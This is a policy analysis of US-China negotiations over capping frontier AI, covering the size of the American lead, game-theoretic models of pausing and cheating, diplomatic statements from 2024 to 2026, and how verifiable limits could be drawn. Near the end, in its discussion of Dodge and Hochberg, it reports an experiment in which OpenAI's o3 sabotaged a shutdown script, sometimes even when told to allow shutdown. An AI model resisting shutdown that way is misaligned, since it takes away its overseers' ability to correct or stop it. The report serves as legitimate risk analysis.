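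James Fearon thinks that even a large AI lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power, because deterrence is so hard to overcome. Kreps and colleagues report in their edited collection that he expects AI neither to make a disarming first strike reliable nor to provide a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, imagine AI that finds submarines in the open ocean, locates mobile missile launchers or shoots down every missile, and they warn of weapons nobody has thought of yet. Fearon's point about testing is strong, because a leader would be staking the country on a first attempt. But it is less reassuring for a state with a small or exposed arsenal, and nobody can say with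 much confidence what a system far more capable than any human could invent.

Fearon's view could make a cap easier or harder to agree on. If superintelligence brings little military advantage but an escaped system could still ruin everyone, states have no temptation to cheat (fourth row). But some people fear an escaped system because they think it could defeat any army. If Fearon persuades them that the damage would be limited too, they are in the last row, where a cap is barely worth having and states gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman's argument would then be much weaker. Scher and colleagues can still argue that AI could push people aside without winning a war.

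Sarah Kreps has a different objection, which applies even if superintelligence would be decisive. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She also thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. A cap that kept both countries just short of superintelligence for decades would prolong that period. Inspections would remove some uncertainty, though, and the open data centres of Plan A would remove more.

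Even if Fearon is right, some governments may not believe him. Mueller warns that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. If American leaders shared Fearon's view and Chinese leaders did not, Washington could reassure Beijing by accepting a limit on an advantage that Washington did not expect to gain. It would still have to give up the civil benefits and convince Beijing that it was not secretly hoping to gain the advantage.

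## How the size of the lead changes what each side will accept

The games so far have mostly treated the United States and China as equals, but American companies are ahead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The leading and trailing countries lose different things under a cap, so they may want it to prevent different dangers.

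### How far behind China is

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap appeared to be about two months. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide because developers can train on public tests, even by accident, but CAISI is part of one rival's government.

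The lag also differs by ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December, but matched one from February at hacking. The lag was therefore about six months overall and about four in hacking.

A lead of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts at building attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on the target, and the best models did so 20 times on average. The testers call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack once in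 ten tries.

Estimates from the autumn disagree on whether the US lead over China is narrowing or growing. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. But a test on which both countries' best models score above 80 may be too easy to show a lead. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that China was six to seven months behind and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made their models harder to distil.

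Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models. Nobody outside the companies and governments knows how far apart their unreleased models are. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but this figure is not directly comparable with the seven-month average for China because the two averages cover different periods.

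### What each side would rather limit

A leading state tends to favour agreements that stop a capability from spreading. CNAS wants Washington to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to deny China computing power that would bring military or strategic advantages. An agreement against terrorist use fits that strategy because it would leave American companies free to train better models.

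Limits on releasing model weights fall hardest on Chinese companies, which use open release to win customers. Washington also has a safety reason for such limits, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But Beijing would find it hard to tell whether Washington was acting for safety or for commercial advantage.

A follower has more to gain from limits on the leader, such as a cap on automated AI research or superintelligence, because they would spare it a race it expects to lose.

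In the earlier game, a race to build uncontrollable systems, automated research or superintelligence was worth −17 to each state, and a cap was worth −1. A leader that expects to stay ahead throughout a race adds the value of its lead to the −17, so it prefers to race once the lead is worth more than 16. Building uncontrollable systems alone brings a strategic gain of only 5, so no lead is large enough to make the leader prefer a race. The gain from building alone is 30 for automated research and 60 for superintelligence, so the leader would have to keep a little over half of it in the first case and a little over a quarter in the second. The leader therefore has the most reason to refuse caps on automated research and superintelligence, which are the caps the follower most wants.

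A bargain may still be possible. In the earlier example, where the leader's edge in automated research was worth 20 points, the leader loses 4 points by accepting a cap and the follower gains 36. The follower could offer something in return, such as strict limits on publishing model weights. Each country would then get the limit it cared about most, without having to share the other's main fear.

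A longer lead might not make the leader more willing to slow down. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks Washington overrates China's strengths outside chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips needed to use it for AI. If Qian is right, stricter export controls will not by themselves make Washington comfortable with a pause. An agreement might do more, because it would limit China as well.

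### Freezing an unequal position

If the United States and China stopped all work on more capable AI, the gap between them would stay as it was. American companies and intelligence agencies would keep using better models, and China would have agreed to remain second. In a 1922 naval treaty, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, but in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

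Unlike a complete halt, a cap on training compute alone would let the follower keep training models up to the limit. If China had enough chips, its best models could catch up with America's by using methods learned from the American models. The United States would keep the other advantages of having more chips, but its lead in models would shrink. It would therefore have reason to prefer a complete halt, while China would have reason to prefer a cap. But a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose would also keep the follower from catching up, unless the leader had to retire its best models.

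### An agreement made under threat of war

A follower with nothing to offer could try to make racing more dangerous for the leader. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Lisa Thiergart imagine such a case. In early 2026 an American company, working with the US government, builds AI that can do almost any job that can be done remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the model. Beijing fears that the Americans will use it to improve AI far beyond human level, and threatens war unless they stop.

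The American and Chinese governments accept a mostly one-sided agreement to avoid a war that might become nuclear. Chinese inspectors check that American development is moving slowly, while China faces few checks because it has little computing power to monitor. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart call the scenario plausible but do not predict it, and no such system appeared in early 2026. The threat would work only if Washington believed it, and few people would believe that China would risk nuclear war over a somewhat better hacking model. So a state that is behind can use this threat to demand a cap on superintelligence or automated research, but hardly on anything less.

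Washington would also want more inspections in China than the story allows. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide one. Twenty such clusters, linked together, would have 100,000 chips. China's chip shortage would make this harder, but inspectors would need to know where the chips were to rule out a hidden network. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret data centres.

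They also accept that the United States might not need an international agreement for a while if it kept its lead through export controls and very good security for model weights, because it could then slow its own companies by law. How long that would work depends on how quickly a rival would catch up once the leader stopped.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower has to close most of the last part of the gap through its own research.

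Let u be the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace, then

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. These numbers fit the formula if u is about 3.9, which means that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share directly, and it follows from the assumed 12 months. If the lag were eight months, the share would be 58%. Scher and colleagues estimated China's catch-up time at only six months.

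A leader that slows down alone can also make the world less safe. In Gan's simulation, a domestic limit on monthly risk cuts the chance of catastrophe on the leader's own path from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most when AI is most capable, which is when the unrestrained follower catches up. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the worldwide chance falls to 29%. The scenario is illustrative, so the difference between the two policies matters more than the exact percentages.

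### Why the time to respond runs down

In Gan's joint pause, both countries stop work on more capable AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but if the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, its additional chips let it catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

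Gan assigns each state a value of 2.5 for a pause, 1 for a race, and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. A state that is caught in time gets 1, because its rival restarts training. Cheating is no longer better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

Using Gan's numbers, monitoring good enough to provide that chance lowers each state's payoff by about 10.3 divided by the number of months available to respond. With 12 months, the reduction is 0.86, so the pause is still worth 1.64, more than a race. With 5.7 months, the reduction is 1.80, so the pause is worth only 0.70 and both states would rather race. The pause and the race are worth the same when about 6.9 months remain, 18.9 months into the pause.

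| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause is worth its monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would have 60% of control after a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
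| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

The example only works up to 31.8 months because Gan's pause lasts 36 months. Beyond that limit, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

The 60% row shows how freezing an unequal position can weaken an agreement. In Gan's game, a pause preserves the share of control each country would have had after a race. A follower with a smaller share gains less from the pause but just as much from successful cheating. Equality doesn't solve the problem either, because a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

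### What the model assumes

Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Some of Gan's other assumptions make that time look too short. Gan lets the follower run its whole normal programme in secret, whereas a cheater under Plan A would have only the few chips that inspectors missed and would advance much more slowly. The countries could also agree to stop adding chips, which would keep the response time in Gan's model from shrinking.

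Other assumptions make the time look too long. In Gan's pause, both countries stop all capability research, whereas a cap on training compute alone would let them keep improving their algorithms. The monitoring cost also leaves out the loss of secrets, and China could catch up faster if its inspectors learned American methods. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods might therefore shorten the time to respond, though it also makes cheating easier to notice.

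The result also depends on what counts as losing. Gan treats the leader as having lost once the follower's models surpass the leader's paused ones. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. In the game, the follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

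### Which targets leave time to respond

When the danger is that AI could help terrorists make weapons, the public release of a capable model matters more than a rival state secretly catching up. If open models trail closed ones by four months, governments have about four months to prepare defences after an ability first appears, unless they agree to limit releases.

Offensive cyber leaves less time than Gan's model suggests, because a follower can benefit from a better hacking model without overtaking the leader.

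Automated AI research is the hardest case. Once a follower's AI can do much of the research, the follower depends less on learning from the leader, and its progress no longer slows as it catches up. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research closes a six-month gap in six months, less than the 6.9 months the agreement needs. A cap would leave more time if it took effect before the follower's AI could do much of the research.

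If nobody can control the systems, a cheater gains little by catching up, so responding quickly matters less. But a leader that fears catastrophe may not respond at all. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. A follower confident that it can control its own systems could take advantage of the leader's reluctance.

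Superintelligence can leave the most time before a breach becomes decisive, provided the cap is far enough below it, because a cheater would have to reach the paused frontier and go well beyond it. Gan also considers two equal countries. A pause between them is worth the monitoring it requires until month 22.8 if a breach becomes decisive only after 18 months of full-speed progress, but it is never worth it if six months are enough.

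As the leader, the United States would be closer to superintelligence, so China would have less time to respond to American cheating than the United States would have to respond to Chinese cheating. A cap on superintelligence would therefore need the closest inspections in the United States, which would have less reason to want the cap.

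## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

If the earlier games are roughly right, the United States and China should agree most easily about AI dangers that give neither of them power, and say little about automated research and superintelligence, where the leader would give up the most. Their public statements since 2024 mostly fit that prediction. But even where agreement should be easiest, they have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and have not limited any AI model.

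### From Lima to Washington

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement did not change either country's arsenal or set rules for AI models.

President Trump took office two months later and visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi was still using in November. Also in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the AI talks, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. According to a Fudan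 University analysis (2026), the summit gave AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes how the two sides set out what they wanted to discuss in late summer. In late August, Bessent again proposed guardrails to keep powerful models from non-state groups. At about the same time, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two principles that many observers took as Beijing's conditions: negotiators should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should prove that any rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own.

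The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest either government has publicly come to the idea of a target capability. It is unclear which capabilities Beijing meant, and regulating a capability need not mean limiting the size of training runs.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents when they met on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the White House, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

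The summit produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue will cover the "risks and benefits" of the technology and that the White House promised the next meeting by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

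### Shenzhen

On November 10 Bessent described his hopes for the next summit to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and said both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

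On November 15 the State Department announced that ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groupings. A day later the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

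Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, again alongside an APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI and drug control and an action plan for the wider relationship. As AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

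Trump also promised at the White House that day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

It is unclear whether the dialogue that the White House had promised by November ever met. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and AI came up between the leaders, but there is no public sign of a separate session. On November 16, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly.

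The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Florida, which had not taken place by early December. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* ("Trump does not expect Putin at the G20 summit in Florida") gives its dates as December 14 and 15 and expects Trump and Xi to meet there for the fourth time since May. They also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, which will limit the time for AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda, so any result on AI would probably come from the two leaders rather than the group.

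### Comparing the two accounts

The table sets out what each government has said on the same subjects in its statements from July to November 2026.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's words, "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
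| Testing | Share methods for testing models before release | Proposed joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm |
| Human control | Keep human judgement in command | AI must always remain under human control |
| Military decisions | Humans must take part in major operations | No written pledge |
| Safeguards | "Joint guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination, with no mechanism named |
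| Global rules | Opposed | Xi wants shared rules and technical standards |
| Limits on training | None proposed | None proposed |

The incident channel is the only specific measure that both governments have announced in matching terms. On most other subjects, their accounts of the outcome differ, and the Chinese ones are usually more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for guarding against AI safety risks together. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no agreed safety mechanism.

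In 2024 the two governments made a narrow written promise about nuclear weapons. Their 2026 promise on military AI is much broader, but it rests on what an American official, Bessent, said on television, and VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. Xi's general phrase about human control may cover it, or Chinese officials may think they agreed to something narrower. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could mean very different things. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would check compliance.

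If these governments ever negotiated a training cap, they would need much more than this. If one side had announced the limit and the other had only implied it, each would be likely to accuse the other of cheating.

### What each side turned down

Trump told the APEC summit on the day he met Xi that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed care. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also promised not to allow such regulation.

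The joint guardrails Trump announced a day later don't necessarily contradict this. He seems to object most to international bodies and rules for everyone, and he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". A cap agreed between Washington and Beijing might avoid the charge of globalism, but it would still "control or stifle" AI development.

Bessent had already rejected a pause on different grounds on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this fits an assurance game, since it implies that Washington might hold back if Beijing did. The Center for American Progress allows for that reading, but also for a gloomier one in which Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Trump's November 20 remark that "Whoever wins SI wins," quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in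 ties* (2026), supports the second reading, because a president who believes that is likely to see a prisoner's dilemma.

Washington can restrain its companies. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew the models for weeks. The Center for American Progress says the administration has since built what amounts to a secret licensing system for frontier models. So when Bessent says the United States can't pause, he is describing a choice about China more than a legal or practical obstacle.

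Beijing's position is less clear. No Chinese leader appears to have publicly refused to slow AI development, and the claim that China won't pause comes from Bessent. The CCTV principles suggest the same, because their demand to separate security from competition is partly a warning against using safety to hold China back. But Xi has also called for shared global rules, and his reported remarks don't rule out a limit on training. It is unknown whether he would accept one, since nobody seems to have asked him publicly.

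Neither government represents the views of everyone who may later influence AI policy. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans suffered setbacks in that month's elections, but this does not mean Congress would adopt her plan.

### Which dangers are on the table

Runaway agents have the clearest place in the talks because they are the main reason the incident channel exists. Experts who spoke to VOA differed on how much else it might cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders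 should hear quickly about any incident involving the systems that control nuclear weapons. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not said which incidents would count.

The American list has included attacks by terrorists and criminals since May. Before the November summit, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would cover managing misuse. Washington had earlier suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress. Neither government would have to give up much under such an agreement.

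The main addition in Shenzhen was a pledge on military autonomy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to decide faster than their enemies, so keeping the pledge might mean giving up something China wants. But the pledge concerns how armed forces use AI, and both countries can still build systems of any ability.

None of the public statements mentions automated AI research. The closest is the category of accidents during research in Sisson's proposal, which would cover an agent that broke out of a laboratory but not a laboratory where AI did all the research and nothing went wrong. Yet more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, later endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that asked Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

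The talks also leave out state hacking, covering only cyberattacks by escaped agents or private groups, although both governments break into each other's networks. Bessent even used the danger to argue against restraint, saying that an American lead was the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

A limit on training is also absent, and the measures the governments have discussed would not lead directly to one, because a cap would have to apply earlier. Pre-release tests take place after a company has trained the model, and the incident channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong.

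### Why they are talking

The GCSP article presents the Strategic Foresight Group's case for optimism. The group, a research organisation that published a report on extreme AI risks in July 2026, argues that governments with very different politics already fear the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. South Korea's rules and China's technical standards give special attention to models trained with roughly 10^26 FLOP, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives proposes a similar threshold. The group thinks an international threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP is achievable.

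It also argues from history that governments began regulating air travel, nuclear safety and disease with narrow, practical measures that grew, rather than with complete systems of rules. That's a fair argument for starting small, but those measures mostly made a useful activity safer, while a cap would forbid an activity that some people consider useful. The compute thresholds are also meant to trigger scrutiny, not to stop training. They show that officials in both countries are used to counting FLOP, which would help with a cap, but they don't show that either government wants one.

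The Center for American Progress relies less on common values, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party cares most about staying in power and that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks its own laboratories are under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing would want to know what Washington is doing about the risk, even if it doesn't trust Washington. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed. She regards the attack on Hugging Face as the most vivid evidence so far.

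In September the think tank proposed five results for the talks, and only some have followed.

- An emergency channel: the two governments have agreed to one.
- A definition of a genuine security threat: none has appeared.
- A working group on the pace of development, with a date: the dialogue has a schedule, but no stated aim of slowing anything.
- A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public: none has appeared, though Bessent wants to exchange testing methods.
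- A joint presidential statement on loss of control: the governments published separate accounts of the September summit.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each sees a reason to keep competing. The November summit was consistent with this view. It added a spoken rule and an unexplained promise, in the same week as new American chip restrictions. But his estimate applies to the current relationship, which a serious accident could change. He still values the talks as a way for each government to learn what the other fears.

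China may also be talking about AI partly to advance its trade interests. After the Beijing summit, CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Xi wanted to prolong the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave a similar explanation for Xi's warm welcome in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese observers have similar suspicions about the US. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Both suspicions could be correct without making the shared dangers less real, but they suggest that negotiations over a cap would eventually have to cover chip controls.

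The harshest reading comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by NIPP. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Chinese Communist Party ensured that Chinese companies did not. Second, it knows it is behind and could overtake its rivals by speeding up while they slowed down. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

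The second reason is plausible, but a follower can want the leader to slow down without planning to cheat. The first reason is a claim about intentions, which Dodge and Hochberg support with China's record on trade agreements and the behaviour of other states. They also treat China's calls for global governance as calls for arms control. To trap the United States with a limit on training, Beijing would have to propose or accept one, and it has publicly done neither.

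Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody could verify a limit, because nobody could inspect or cap chips' working hours, model weights or engineering talent. This overstates the problem for the largest training runs, which outsiders can often detect. Their argument is much stronger against rules about use, such as the military pledge, because compliance depends on what happens inside a command post.

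Their article treats the danger as serious. They describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 runs even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that finding a way to control the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". For that control, they look to chip-making tools, advanced chips and engineering talent, which the United States and its allies can withhold without China's agreement.

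## Drawing a line both sides can recognise

Washington and Beijing have promised to warn each other about AI incidents without saying what counts as one. A training cap would have to be more precise, because a company needs to know before it starts a run whether the run is legal, and a rival government needs to know afterwards whether the company obeyed. Negotiators therefore have to choose one limit out of many, and both sides must still recognise it when they no longer trust each other.

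### Why "none" holds better than "some"

In most negotiations, both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no deal. Each could hold out for more, knowing that the other might give way, so their interests alone don't determine which outcome they choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) argues that they settle on one that stands out, because each expects the other to expect it. Such an outcome, called a focal point, may stand out because it is simple, has a precedent, or is unlike any outcome near it.

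A negotiator who has demanded 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm there. If he drops to 49%, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding. In the same way, a retreating army can make a stand at a river, because both armies can see why it would stop there. Anyone holding such a position can argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

Schelling applies this to poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides could have allowed gas against soldiers only, or only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer than a complete ban, but each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended all restraint. Both sides could recognise "no gas" without guessing. Schelling concludes that agreements reached without full communication need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, since a difference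 of degree gives nobody a reason to stop.

He applied the same reasoning to the Korean War in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If a government may use ten nuclear weapons, it has no obvious reason not to use eleven, and if it may bomb one bridge with them, a second target will soon look almost as compelling. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than the same weight of high explosive, but everybody treats the two as different, and that belief is enough to maintain the line between them.

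This is mildly encouraging for a compute cap. FLOP can make a good limit if both sides see the line in the same place, even if critics are right that it measures danger poorly. But nobody proposes to ban all AI training, so negotiators would have to agree on how much to allow, and nothing in particular happens to a model when its training passes 10^25 operations.

Schelling was mostly writing about enemies who could not talk freely. He thought negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Governments negotiating a cap would have both, so they could write a complicated limit. But after signing, each would again have to guess the other's intentions whenever it saw something odd at a data centre, and a simple limit would leave less to guess.

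### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both kinds of line on nuclear testing. In 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, which is a difference of kind. In July 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for numerical caps and think it hindered the development of larger warheads at least somewhat.

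Neither side could put instruments at the other's test site, so seismologists recorded the shaking from far away and converted it into an estimate of the explosion's power. The conversion depends on the rock. American formulas came from tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground absorbs much of the shock. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sat on rock that carries the shock better, so without a correction the American formulas could make a Soviet test look two or three times as powerful as it was.

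American experts agreed that they needed a correction but argued for years about its size. Even with the right correction, an estimate of a single test made from far away could be off by a factor of nearly two, so a test measured at 250 kilotons might have been legal. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

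The negotiators had expected some of this. They agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, and they planned to exchange geological data and calibrate their instruments on explosions of known size. But the exchange depended on ratification, which did not come until 1990. In 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site with a cable buried close to the bomb. A new protocol then gave both sides the right to make such measurements for larger tests.

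The limit worked better than the instruments. Both governments said they would respect 150 kilotons although the treaty was not yet in force, and neither seems to have openly tested above it after the limit's 1976 starting date. A numerical limit can therefore hold between enemies, but it can also lead to years of accusations that reduce the trust the next agreement will need.

A government estimating a rival's training run from outside would be in much the same position as the seismologists. Suppose satellite pictures and power use suggest that a site ran the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. At full speed, the chips would perform about 2.6×10^25 operations. Chips never reach full speed in a large run. If these averaged between 30% and 50% of it, the total would be between 7.7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25, so the observer could not tell whether the run had crossed a limit of 10^25.

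### Words, tests and numbers

Negotiators could define an AI limit as a forbidden ability, a test score, or an amount of training compute, each of which has a different weakness.

| | "No superintelligence" | A test score | A FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | Perhaps nobody until it is too late | Anyone allowed to test the finished model | Inspectors at the data centre; outsiders only roughly |
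| How could a government argue it away? | "Our system isn't that capable" | "The test was unfair" or "that was a different version" | "Those operations don't count" |
| How fast does it go out of date? | Slowly | Sometimes within months | Steadily, as algorithms improve |

The phrase "no superintelligence" comes closest to "no gas", since it allows none at all. But gas is easy to recognise. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and no inspector could safely check whether a system meets that definition. The word has also become less useful since the Trump administration began applying it to AI in general. An American official who promised "no superintelligence" could now seem to be banning all AI.

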